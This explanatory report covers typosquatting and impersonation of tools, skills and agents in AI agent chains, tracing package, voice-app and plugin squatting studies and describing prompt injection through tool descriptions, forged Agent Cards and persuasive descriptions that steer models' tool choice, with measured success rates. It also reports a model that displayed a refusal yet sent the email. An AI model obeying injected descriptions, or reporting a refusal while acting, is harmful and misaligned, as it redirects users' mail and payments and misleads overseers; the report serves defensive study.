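# Typosquatting and impersonation of third-party AI agents and tools in agent chains

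## How an agent chain finds, chooses and trusts its components

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries it out. Agents increasingly work in chains, where several agents and tools pass work and results to one another to finish a task. Few companies write every part of a chain themselves. Most take tools, written instructions and whole agents from public catalogues, much as programmers have long used code libraries written by strangers. Some chains also search for new parts in the middle of a job.

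Typosquatting and impersonation exploit this habit. A typosquatter registers a name close to a real one so that people or programs mistake it for the real one. An impersonator copies the name, publisher, description or behaviour of a real component (any tool, skill, tool server or agent that a chain uses), with or without a misspelling. Neither attacker has to break into the real component or its publisher's accounts, so the attack takes fairly few resources. The *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) makes the same point about lookalike code packages.

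### Paying an invoice with other people's parts

Suppose a clerk at a small manufacturer gives the firm's AI accounts assistant a supplier's invoice and asks it to pay the invoice and tell the supplier. The request goes to an orchestrator, the agent or program that splits a task and decides which agent or tool handles each part. This one needs a way to send email, a way to move money, and some guidance on checking an invoice against an order, all of which come from strangers.

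The email tool comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations. Ten applications and fifty tools could therefore need up to 500 integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, which makes 60 implementations. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. Each tool is a function with a name, a description and some parameters, which for the email tool are a recipient, a subject and a text. To send an email, the model writes out the tool's name and parameters, and the host, the application that runs the model and connects to the servers, makes the call.

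To move money, the orchestrator uses a "payments" agent that a separate company runs on its own machines. It reaches this agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025. A tool performs one defined operation, whereas an A2A agent accepts a task and works out how to do it. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file with its name, abilities and address, which other agents read to decide whether to send it work. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), the client agent then formulates a task, the remote agent works on it, the two may exchange messages along the way, and the final output comes back as an "artifact". A2A supports standard login methods between agents. A successful login establishes that the remote agent holds valid credentials, but not that it belongs to the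 payments company the clerk has in mind.

The guidance on checking invoices is a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. A short header contains the skill's name and a description of when to use it. The agent loads the rest only when it judges the skill relevant to the request.

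Registries are catalogues from which people or agents can find and install all these kinds of components. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries and found two registry designs. Centralised registries, such as the JavaScript package registry npm, store the files themselves. Decentralised registries only list servers and link to files stored elsewhere, usually on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a server's listing and the program a person runs can have different owners. A2A discovery services do a similar job for agents.

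ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, had to pass a mix of automated and human review before publication, and their code stayed on the plugin maker's servers. Li, Wu and colleagues note that neither MCP nor the major skill marketplaces, which list hundreds of thousands of packages, require review.

### From a name to an action

Between the clerk's request and the money leaving the account lie several decisions, and a person makes only some of them.

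| Step | Who decides | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| A need arises | The person sets the task; the orchestrator splits it | None |
| A name or description appears | A person, a configuration file or the model | None |
| Name resolution picks one component | Registry, host or orchestrator | A text match or a search ranking |
| The host installs the component or connects to it | A person, or the host under a standing permission | One approval, often on the strength of a name and summary |
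| The component's description enters the model's context | Host | Usually none |
| The host calls the component | The model chooses; the host acts | A person's confirmation, unless automatic running is on |
| The model reads the output | Model | The model's own judgement |

Agent chains vary greatly in how much of this happens while they are running. Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* describes a health-data assistant whose developer wrote its twelve tools into the program's code. A stranger's tool cannot enter it mid-conversation, although a tampered library update still could. At the other extreme, the imaginary finance agent in *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a training lesson from the security vendor Snyk, can discover, install and start using a connector within one job.

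Name resolution turns a requested name into a particular component or address. For example, an orchestrator may need to find where to send an invoice given only the name "payments". If it requests an exact name from a package registry, it gets whatever is registered under that name, regardless of who published it. If it searches, it gets a ranked list, and both people and agents tend to choose from such lists by name, summary and position. The link between name and component is even weaker for skills, because an agent selects a skill by how well its description fits the request and may never look up an exact name.

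An agent chain chooses a component by name and loads its code in separate steps. A malware scan during loading can establish that the code is clean, but not that it is the code anyone intended to use.

Resolution can also go wrong among components that are already connected. The blog post *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) describes an agent that needs the tool "report_finance", but the tool registry returns a malicious tool named "report", so the query and its data go to the wrong place. Li and Gao found that when two servers offer tools with the same name, an MCP host may call the one on the unintended server. Anbiaee and colleagues trace the problem to the protocol, which does not require a check that ties an executable component to its provider's identity.

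The next step is installation or connection. For an MCP server, this usually means adding an entry to the host's configuration file. A remote server needs only a web address. A local server needs a command that starts a program on the user's machine, so a mistake in its name can put a stranger's code on the clerk's computer before the model makes any request. Users generally approve a skill once, and its instructions keep their authority in later sessions without new approval for each action. An approved skill's access depends on the product that runs it. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the same skill file runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's programming interface but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, its coding tool, which now also offers isolation as an option.

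One team's approval can also extend to other agents. In Snyk's fictional company, once one team connects the email connector, the registry records it as approved, and the debt collection and procurement agents then use it without further review.

Once connected, the host requests each server's tool names, parameters and descriptions and merges them into one list. It sends this list to the model with its own standing instructions and the conversation so far, so the stranger's description of the email tool appears alongside text from the user and the host's maker. A well-written description can lead the model to choose that tool over a rival. It can also carry a prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction even though the user never gave it. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which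 sentences have authority. In Snyk's story, the connector's description contains an instruction to add an extra recipient to every outgoing message, disguised as configuration guidance, and the agent follows it. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists prompt injection first in the 2026 ranking of risks in language-model applications.

MCP keeps a partial boundary between data and instructions because the model works with typed operations and defined parameters. A skill has hardly any such boundary, since it consists of instructions by design. Hosts also fetch descriptions again after a restart or configuration change, so the model may later read text that differs from what a person reviewed before connecting.

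Then the model names a tool and the host calls it. Li and Gao tested four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) with up to three models each, running every experiment five times for each pairing of host and model. None of the hosts verified the model's choice. By default they asked the user to confirm each call, but they also offered an automatic mode, which in its broadest form let every tool on every connected server run without confirmation. Confirmation is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The clerk sees a tool name, an amount and an account number and can judge whether the payment looks right, but the prompt gives very little information for judging whether the component behind the name is the real one.

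The result goes back to the model, which uses it to decide what to do next. If the payments agent reports that the invoice is paid, the orchestrator uses the email tool to tell the supplier. A fake payments agent therefore influences later steps as well as its own, even if it gains no credentials.

### Four kinds of false component

A false component is one that passes itself off as another, or sits under a name its victims expect to be safe. The simplest carries a misspelt name, for instance "weahter-api" in imitation of a skill whose real name is "weather-api". Defenders often measure such closeness by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, where a change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. To get from "weather" to "weahter", replace the "t" with "h" and the following "h" with "t": two changes, so the distance is 2. (Some versions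 of the measure count a swap of neighbouring letters as a single change, which would make it 1.)

A registry could flag every new name within an edit distance of 1 or 2 of a popular one. This would catch "weahter-api", but it would also flag "payment" beside "payments", which two honest companies might well have chosen. It would also miss names that attackers make by adding to a real one. Li and Gao give the example of "github-mcp" as a lookalike for a server properly named "github", a difference of four insertions. The older literature on software packages calls this combosquatting, in which the attacker adds a prefix or suffix of the kind that real projects use, for instance to mark a test version or a type of processor. A person reading "github-mcp" sees no spelling mistake, and the name even looks more specific than the real one.

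An exact copy of a name that its owner never registered has an edit distance of zero, so there is no misspelling to find either. Suppose the manufacturer's programmers wrote an internal payments connector and never claimed its name on the public registry. An outsider can claim it there. Software that checks the public registry before the private one, or prefers whichever copy has the higher version number, will then fetch the outsider's. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) distinguishes it from typosquatting because it exploits the package manager's rules for resolving names rather than a person's typing error. Abandoned names can also be copied exactly. When the owner of a GitHub account renames or deletes it, a stranger may be able to register the old account name and recreate the server that registries still link to. Li and Gao counted 304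 MCP servers open to takeover through renamed accounts.

When an attacker copies an agent's description or claimed abilities, the name hardly matters. The attacker can publish an Agent Card that claims to handle payments in every currency, or copy a real payments agent's card under another name, and wait for orchestrators that choose agents by ability. *package security problems for ai agents* likens a card that overstates an agent's abilities to a package that claims false capabilities in its manifest, the file that describes its contents. Comparing names will not detect these attacks, so a defender has to check who published the card and whether the agent can do what the card claims.

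The last kind exploits names that language models hallucinate. When asked for code or a connector, a model sometimes gives a plausible name that belongs to no existing component. If the model gives the same name often, an attacker can register it and wait for the model to suggest it again. Because there is no original component, users have nothing to compare the attacker's version against, and there is no rightful owner who might notice it and complain.

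An attacker can combine a misspelt name with a faithful copy of the real agent's card. A fake payments agent made this way would get past a person who reads the description and a program that matches abilities, and only a close look at the name would expose it.

### The OWASP entry

The reference that security teams most often share for these risks is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP (2025) released the list on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts and practitioners. Its fourth entry, ASI04, covers agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who helped lead the project, wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) that MCP and A2A had shown how easily attackers could poison components at run time. *Security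 Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) also describes the entry as covering tools and plugins that a system assembles while it runs.

Impersonation and typosquatting form one item within that entry. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04*, a security vendor's summary, describes the item as lookalike service names that redirect tool resolution. This defines the attack by its effect, a request that ends up at the wrong component, so it covers cloned services as well as misspelt ones. It fits hallucinated names less well, because the request had no right destination to begin with. The package-related scenarios appear in all ten categories of the list, not just ASI04, according to *package security problems for ai agents*.

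Velida counts nine controls in the entry. Under the one on dependencies, developers should keep a list of approved components, fix their versions, scan for typosquats in package registries and agent frameworks, and verify each component's origin before installing or activating it. A typosquat scan compares names, so it can help with misspellings. For an exact copy of an unclaimed name, or a copied Agent Card, developers have to rely on the approved list and the origin check.

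## Lookalike names before agent protocols, 2016 to 2024

Attackers first used lookalike names in web addresses, as Edge (2016) explains in *Typosquatting in package repositories*. In 2015 Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, wondered whether lookalike names would also work on package managers, the programs that fetch code libraries by name.

### Misspelt packages

A package manager fetches whatever package matches the name the programmer types. The main registries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby (PyPI, npm and RubyGems) let anyone publish under any unused name without review, and Tschacher found a way to run code during installation on all three. A typo could therefore run a stranger's code before the programmer used the library.

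Over several months, Tschacher uploaded 214 packages to the three registries. *Typosquatting package managers* (Tschacher, 2016) gives three sources for their names. He came up with some by guessing which mistakes people make. Others were the names of modules built into a programming language, which were available because nobody needs to install those modules. An algorithm based on edit distance generated the other 166, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Each package contained a small program that warned the user of a possible mistake and sent details to a university server, including the computer's IP address and whether the program had administrator rights.

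The server logged 17,289 distinct IP addresses: 15,221 through PyPI, 1,631 through RubyGems and 525 through npm, with a little overlap. At least 43.6% of installations ran with administrator rights, which a real attacker could have used to take over the machine. The number of IP addresses is only a rough estimate of the number of victims, since a whole office can share one address and automatic mirrors copy packages that nobody requested, but a student had still got his code onto thousands of computers.

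Installations varied widely between packages, with an average of 92 and a standard deviation of 433. The most successful name, "urllib2", reached 3,929 addresses in under two weeks. It was the correctly spelt name of a module that came with Python, but programmers mistakenly thought they had to fetch it from the registry.

Tschacher suggested that registries alert their administrators when someone registers a name spelled much like a popular one, and block nonexistent names that many users request. The second measure would also cover cases like "urllib2", because it relies on what people request rather than on spelling. He also wanted package managers to stop running a package's code during installation.

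Packagist, the registry for the PHP language, already had a partial defence because every package name begins with its publisher's name. Boggiano (2016), in *Typo Squatting and Packagist*, quotes Tschacher's praise for this design, which stops strangers from registering a misspelt package under someone else's prefix. An attacker can still register a misspelling of the prefix itself. These prefixes are an early form of the scopes that later registries use.

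Programmers may mistype a package name, and *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) adds that they may also copy a wrong name from a tutorial or get one from a language model that invented the package.

### The right name from the wrong place

In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that an attacker could get a company to download a fake package without anyone mistyping a name. He used a technique called dependency confusion, publishing packages on public registries under the same names as companies' internal packages. The companies' build tools, which assemble software automatically from a list of required packages, then downloaded his packages instead.

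This worked because of how the tools resolved a name that existed in two places. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, points to an option in pip, Python's package manager, that makes it consult a public and a private registry together. The steps are roughly these:

1. The tool asks both registries for every version of the name.
2. It puts the answers into one list, without giving the private registry priority.
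3. It installs the highest version number on the list.

If the manufacturer's private registry holds version 1.4 of its payments connector and a stranger publishes version 9.0 under the same name, the tool installs 9.0. Preferring the highest number is sensible when every copy of a name has the same owner, because a higher number then means a newer release. But if strangers can publish under that name, any of them can get their package installed by giving it the highest number.

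Birsan's code reached more than 35 companies, including Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix and Tesla, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*. AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack* reports that it ran on several machines in Apple's internal network. Companies paid him over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw.

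In *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, attributes the flaw to the package manager's configuration. A company using pip can avoid it by making its private registry the only place pip looks for packages. But each organisation had to make such fixes itself, one project or build at a time.

### Voice assistants that chose the program

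Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, which let outside developers publish voice apps, came closer to an agent chain because software stood between the user's request and the developer's app. (Amazon calls the apps skills, but they are unrelated to the folders of instructions that agents load.) A user says "Alexa, open" and an app's name, Amazon's servers turn the sound into text, and Alexa passes the conversation to whichever app it matches. Until April 2017, users had to enable an app before using it. After that, Alexa enabled an app automatically when someone asked for it, as *SkillFence* (2022) describes, so users had no installation step at which to reconsider.

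Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) studied Alexa's transcription errors in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*. They sent Alexa 11,460 recordings of single words by 60 American speakers, 50 times each. Alexa transcribed 68.9% correctly. Most of the errors were too inconsistent to be much use to an attacker, but Alexa got 24 of the 188 words wrong more than half the time, each usually as the same wrong word. For example, it often transcribed "coal" as "call", so an attacker who registers an app called "Call" can expect to receive requests meant for "Coal".

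To test this, the researchers used half the speakers to find predictable errors and built 27 pairs of apps from them. They then played the other speakers' recordings to Alexa. In 25 pairs the fake app opened at least once. "Maine" opened for only 3.1% of the requests for "Main", but 18 of the fakes opened for more than half of the requests and three opened for all of them. The fake "Boyle" app never opened, even though Alexa had never transcribed "boil" correctly and nearly always wrote "Boyle". The researchers could not explain why.

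Some fakes worked much better on particular groups of speakers. An app called "Pow" took 65.9% of requests for "Pal" from speakers in the Midland region of the United States, compared with 37.7% overall. A developer who checks an app's name only in their own voice could easily miss this.

Kumar and colleagues ran all these tests in Amazon's developer environment and published nothing to the store. They also searched the store and found 381 pairs of apps with confusable names. Eight pairs looked suspicious, but the researchers had "no clear evidence" that anyone had squatted on purpose. However, one user of an app about the rock band Phish complained of getting facts about fish. The researchers also calculated that 16,836 of 23,238 app names were open to attack in theory. I would not rely on that figure, because the model behind it had predicted errors for 12,869 new words and was right about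 only 3,606.

Even with perfect transcription, a voice assistant could open the wrong app because of how it matched names. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2019), in *Dangerous Skills*, found that Amazon's and Google's assistants both looked for the longest app name contained in the user's words. If a store holds both "sleep sounds" and "sleep sounds please", a user who asks for the first and adds "please" will get the second. In a survey of 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, half of the Amazon users and 41% of the Google users included "please" at least once when giving examples of what they say. Across both groups, 28% had at some point opened an app they did not mean to.

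The researchers tested fake apps that added a word to the names of ten real apps on each platform. On Alexa, the fakes with "please", "the" or "app" in their names opened for all ten targets, and those with "my" opened for seven. Google blocked most of these added words, but respelled versions of the blocked words got through every time. Amazon also allowed exact duplicates. Its store had 66 apps that users could open by saying "cat facts", and Alexa selected one by an undisclosed rule that appeared random.

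Speech recognition errors made matters worse. When 20 people each read out 100 app names per platform, Alexa got an average of 45 names wrong every time and Google Assistant 6. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018), used only five people and reported a figure of 31 for Alexa, so the result depends a good deal on the speaker.

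This team also ran a live test, which Kumar and colleagues did not. They published four harmless imitations of a popular sleep-sounds app, along with a control app whose name resembled no other. The table shows their use over three weeks.

| Name the user says | Users | Unrecognised requests per user | Immediate exits per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep sounds please | 325 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
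| the sleep sounds | 144 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| incredible fast sleep (control) | 200 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Some users had clearly opened an imitation by mistake. People left the imitations immediately far more often than they left the control, and more than a fifth of the unrecognised requests were for sounds that only the real app offered. It is harder to tell how many users were mistaken. Zhang and colleagues report 2,699 users in a month, but some may have chosen an imitation deliberately, as the control's 200 users presumably chose the control.

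A malicious voice app could also deceive users after they had opened it. While a voice app was running, it received nearly everything the user said, including requests meant for Alexa. A malicious app could pretend to hand over to a bank's app and then ask for account details in the bank's name. It could also say "Goodbye" and keep listening. Zhang and colleagues call this voice masquerading. In their survey, 91% of Alexa users said they used "stop" to end an app, but Alexa passed that word to the app and left it to shut itself down. Only 14% used "exit", which Alexa enforced. The researchers' live apps received 52 requests to switch to another app and 485 to stop or cancel, and the researchers exploited none of them.

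### Measuring how alike two names sound

Ordinary edit distance is a poor guide to spoken names, so Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to sounds. They gave a low cost to swaps between sounds that often replace each other in alternative pronunciations of the same English word. For two sounds a and b, the cost is

cost(a, b) = 1 − [S(a, b) + S(b, a)] / [F(a) + F(b)]

where F counts how often each sound occurs in 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations, and S counts how often one sound replaces the other. If two sounds occur 100 times each and replace each other 40 times in total, swapping them costs 1 − 40/200 = 0.8. The distance between two names is the cheapest set of changes that turns one into the other.

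The scanner flagged 4,718 of 19,670 Alexa apps as having a confusable rival, using a distance limit of 1 and allowing for common additions such as "please". Without identically spelt names, the number falls to 2,630. These counts measure opportunities for confusion, and many developers probably chose similar names only because their apps covered the same subject, such as cat facts. A few names are harder to explain this way, such as "me a dog fact", which makes little sense except as a way to catch people saying "tell me a dog fact" to a popular app called "dog fact".

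Zhang and colleagues got five imitation apps past Amazon's review and one past Google's, and reported their findings to the companies in February 2018. Both companies acknowledged the problems as new and serious. The only specific change the researchers mention is that Amazon began detecting empty recordings, which a fake app could use to stay open silently.

*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), a study of 90,194 Alexa apps, showed that a developer could publish under any company's name. The name in the store was therefore weak evidence of who had made an app. The study also showed that developers could change an app's code after approval, which made a passed review weak evidence of what the app would do later. Threatpost (2021) reported that Amazon dismissed the claim of a security threat.

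### Plugins that competed for the model's attention

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. Each plugin had one description for users and another for the model, which used the second to decide when to call an enabled plugin. Matching a request to a plugin now depended on how a language model interpreted text that the plugin's own developer had written.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) sets out a framework of the ways users, plugins and the platform could attack one another. The researchers examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store as of 6 June 2023 and tried out those that looked risky. Although the store reviewed its plugins, Upskillr and Scraper each appeared in it twice. The two copies of Upskillr had the same code base but ran on different developers' websites, and only one site offered a matching service. The copy on the other site did not respond when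 the researchers tried it, so they could not establish whether its developer meant any harm.

A plugin could also receive requests meant for another without copying its name. The beauty retailer Tira had its own plugin, but users could also shop there through Jio, a separate company's plugin. When a user with both enabled asked specifically for Tira, ChatGPT called Jio. Iqbal and colleagues call this functionality squatting. They also describe topic squatting, in which a plugin claims all requests on a subject. Expedia's description included an instruction to always use it for any travel question. When the researchers enabled it with two other travel plugins, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which one the user preferred.

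Expedia is a real company and was not impersonating anyone, but an impostor could write the same kind of sentence. The evidence is thin, though. Iqbal and colleagues counted 12 plugins that could potentially take another plugin's requests and 14 that could potentially take over a topic, but they backed their examples with individual conversations and gave no success rates. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, arguing that users and other plugins were also at risk.

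### Copies in the app stores

OpenAI later moved the plugin mechanism into GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people can make without programming. A GPT is mostly a name, a description and written instructions, all easy to copy. Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, collected 785,129 such apps from six stores, most of them from OpenAI's GPT Store.

Researchers began with a tool for finding lookalike mobile apps. It generated 625 variants of ten popular names, which led them to 28 squatting apps, but a manual search found another 34 that the tool had missed. They then built a broader tool, which found 206 candidates for the same ten names. Of these, 114 were cases of combosquatting, in which a descriptive word is added to the original name.

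Exact copies of names were also common because the stores allowed duplicates. Xie and colleagues found 7,119 apps that shared a name with one of the 1,000 most popular, but the shared names included "Translator" and "Resume Builder", which many people would choose independently. They give two different totals for altered names, 5,187 and 5,834, and the count drops to 2,871 when they exclude very common names.

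Copied text is somewhat better evidence of imitation. Across the six stores, 8,765 apps had descriptions identical to another app's, and 1,058 had identical instructions. To find near copies, the researchers scored the similarity of two sets of instructions as 1 minus their edit distance divided by the length of the longer set. They flagged pairs scoring at least 0.95, which allows about 25 changes in a 500-character text. This flagged 1,637 of the 42,544 apps they could compare. But a similarity score cannot show who copied whom or whether one person made both apps.

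The paper found widespread copying but very little theft. In a manual check of 347 squatting apps, it classed 65 (18.7%) as malicious because they broke the stores' rules. Most of these, 16.4% of the sample, steered users towards sexual, violent or otherwise inappropriate content. Only one app linked to an unknown website that might have been used for phishing. Among 370 cloned apps, 18 broke the rules, and about three of those made fraudulent promises.

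### What nobody had shown by late 2024

Birsan showed that automated tools would fetch a stranger's package into a company's network, and Zhang and colleagues showed that real users ended up in the wrong voice app. Evidence of criminals exploiting the newer intermediaries was much weaker. In *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020), researchers changed their own Alexa apps after approval and went undetected for a long time, but found no other malicious apps doing the same. They cautioned that such apps might still exist, since an app can misbehave briefly and then change back.

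None of these studies measured how often a language model picks the wrong one of two similar components. Iqbal and colleagues had seen it happen, but only in a few conversations, which were not enough to separate the effect of a plugin's name from the effects of its description or its place in the list. They also worked with plugins that a user had already enabled. It was still unknown whether a model would find and install a false component by itself and pass its output to other agents before anyone noticed.

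## How agents came to choose between similar tools, late 2024 to 2025

OpenAI ran the ChatGPT plugin store and decided which plugins users could find. When Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, nobody had that role for MCP servers. Anyone could write a server, choose its name and the names of its tools, and list it on one of several competing registries. By May 2025, one registry alone listed more than 13,000 servers (Wang, Li and colleagues, *MPMA*, 2025).

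A2A did the same for whole agents in April 2025. An A2A agent names itself in its Agent Card, and the protocol does not prevent another agent from using the same name. Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), by analysing how they work rather than by attacking them. Agora's agents also name themselves. Only ANP rules out duplicates, because each of its agents has a decentralised identifier, a type of web identifier that is unique by design. Even a unique identifier would not stop one agent from copying another's description.

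### How several lists become one

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier invoice example has connected two email servers, one from its email provider and one from a stranger, and each offers a tool named "send_email". The host fetches each server's tools through a separate client and merges them into one list for the model. To distinguish the two tools, the host can add the server's name to each tool's name, as in the experiments of *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), a study of how the parts of a tool's listing influence a model. The model picks one of these combined names, and the host should then send the call to the server it includes.

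The model therefore has only the server's name, the tool's name, the description and the parameters to choose by. The server's name is usually a label in the host's configuration file, so it does not prove who published the server. The model also cannot look at the code, which *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* calls a "visibility gap" because a tool can behave quite differently from its description.

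If two tools have similar names and the same parameters, an agent can tell them apart only by their descriptions. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) calls description quality the main factor in choosing between servers that do the same job. Experiments mostly support this, although the order in which the tools are listed can also matter a great deal.

### Two tools with one name

Adding the server's name to the list only helps if the host uses it when making the call. Li and Gao found that Cursor, a popular code editor, labelled two same-named tools correctly in the list it sent to the model, but then ignored the labels and called whichever tool came first. If the model chose the email provider's tool but the stranger's server came earlier in the configuration file, the stranger received the email. The other three hosts in the study (Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) did not have this flaw.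 Li and Gao reported it to Cursor and had not received a reply when they wrote their paper.

Name clashes are common. Li and Gao extracted 44,499 tools from MCP servers written in Python, and the most common name, "add", appeared 379 times. Most developers who choose such a name are presumably just describing what the tool does.

A related weakness was that none of the four hosts checked whether a tool the model called was still on the current list. If a user removed a server but continued an old conversation that mentioned its tools, the model could still try to call one of them. In tests with Cline, it did so every time. The call would probably fail, but this is another case of a host acting on a name without checking what it refers to.

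Registries also contain near-duplicates. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in additions such as "mcp" or "server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. These groups do not necessarily contain attacks, since several people may honestly write a connector for the same product, but users often have to choose between packages with uninformative names. On registries that link to GitHub, they also found 139 cases in which a developer had moved to a new account and a server of the same name had appeared under it. The old listings remained and pointed to account names that anyone could claim.

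Cursor always took the first match, but a client could use other rules. Anbiaee and colleagues tested several of them by connecting a client to two MCP servers that offered payment tools with identical names. One server belonged to a bank-approved payment provider and the other to an attacker. The client made the same payment request 100 times under each condition, and the researchers counted how often the request went to the attacker.

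| Client's rule | Condition | Requests that reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first match | Real provider listed first | 0 of 100 |
| Take the first match | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Take the best match to the task | Real provider's description looks more trustworthy | 0 of 100 |
| Take the best match to the task | Attacker's description looks more trustworthy | 100 of 100 |
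| Take the best match, with ties broken at random | Attacker has copied the real description | 52 of 100 |

Most of these results follow directly from the rules, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would give. The client also used a simple scoring formula where a real agent would use a language model, so the test cannot measure how often real payments would go to the wrong provider. It does show that each rule fails under some ordinary condition, because MCP gives the client no reliable way to tell the two providers apart. The researchers did not run the test on the other three protocols, which mainly govern how agents talk to one another rather than how they call named tools.

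A third-party tool can also do harm without being chosen. Li and Gao wrote a tool whose description misled the model about how to fill in the parameters of a genuine email tool. The model chose the genuine tool but replaced the recipient's address with the attacker's. The attack worked in every trial on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline except one with GPT-4o on Windsurf. Claude Desktop sometimes refused to make the call, but in two cases it displayed a refusal and sent the email anyway.

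### "Tool squatting"

In April 2025, *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler) named the wider problem "tool squatting", defined as the "deceptive registration or representation of a tool, capability, or resource" intended to mislead agents or exploit how they find tools.

Their definition covers far more than lookalike names, as their three types of attack make clear:

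- **Registration squatting:** a malicious administrator registers a fake tool or server.
- **Description poisoning:** an insider alters the description of a tool that agents already use.
- **MCP server spoofing:** an insider or outsider runs a server that poses as a known tool.

Both of the paper's worked examples involve insiders. In one, an employee edits the description of a genuine tool for collecting sales data to make agents also send a copy of the data to an outside backup service. In the other, a rogue administrator registers a fake version of a well-known code scanner and gives it access to all the company's code, where it plants backdoors.

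The first example fits the word "squatting" only loosely, because the tool, its name and its server are all genuine. In the second, the attacker is an administrator, which is a problem for the paper's proposed remedy, a registry in which administrators approve every tool. Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes a trustworthy administrator.

They argue from the design of the protocols and report no experiments. They list simulated attacks as future work and leave attacks through A2A to another paper, though they name forged Agent Cards as a threat. In 2025, the security company LevelBlue demonstrated a related attack with an agent whose card exaggerated its abilities to attract tasks. An orchestrator that picks an agent by reading cards faces much the same problem as a model that picks a tool by reading descriptions, and most of the controlled experiments have been on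 tools.

### Steering the choice

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, first offered models two tools with the same function and description. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second correctly. List position may not fully explain the gap, because the researchers added 1 and 2 to the tools' names to distinguish them. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, later found that a number at the end of a tool's name can greatly change how often a model picks it.

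Faghih and colleagues then edited one of the two descriptions. They ran each of 258 requests twice, once in each order, to cancel out the effect of position. In the most successful single edit, they added a sentence that praised the tool and urged the model to use it. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. (A model may call both tools, so some pairs of figures in the study add up to more than 100%.)

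Milder claims also worked, but not on every model. GPT-4.1 was more than four times as likely to use a tool if its description mentioned that someone maintained it. Mentioning a famous company or person raised GPT-4.1's use of the tool by 9% to 44%, but made almost no difference to Qwen's. The models could not check any of these claims. In a wider test on ten models, tools with the praising and urging sentences averaged 81.8% correct use, compared with 7.3% for the originals.

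These tests used bare lists of two tools. Wang and colleagues used a real host, Cline, and eight kinds of MCP server, such as weather, web search and cryptocurrency prices. Their malicious server competed against five others that shared a single name and had reworded versions of the same description, so it would be chosen one time in six (16.67%) by chance. When its description opened with an overt boast, the five models tested chose it every time in almost all settings. Putting the boast in the tool's name also usually worked, but on GPT-4o it sometimes did worse than chance.

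A person reviewing the server might notice a boast like that. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the descriptions in four advertising styles and then tone them down over several rounds. The toned-down versions won this share of requests on average:

| Model | Share of requests won |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.75% |
| Qwen3 | 73.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.81% |
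| GPT-4o | 22.19% |

There were only ten requests for each kind of server, and the averages obscure large differences between kinds. When a server was advertised in one particular style, GPT-4o chose it for all ten web search requests but for only one of the other seventy requests. GPT-4o's low average is therefore weak evidence that it resists this kind of manipulation in general.

The toned-down descriptions were also hard to detect. Five language models acting as reviewers flagged 37.5% of the boastful descriptions as suspicious, 10% of the untouched originals and at most 5% of the toned-down versions. A registry that relied on these reviewers would have rejected honest servers more often than disguised ones.

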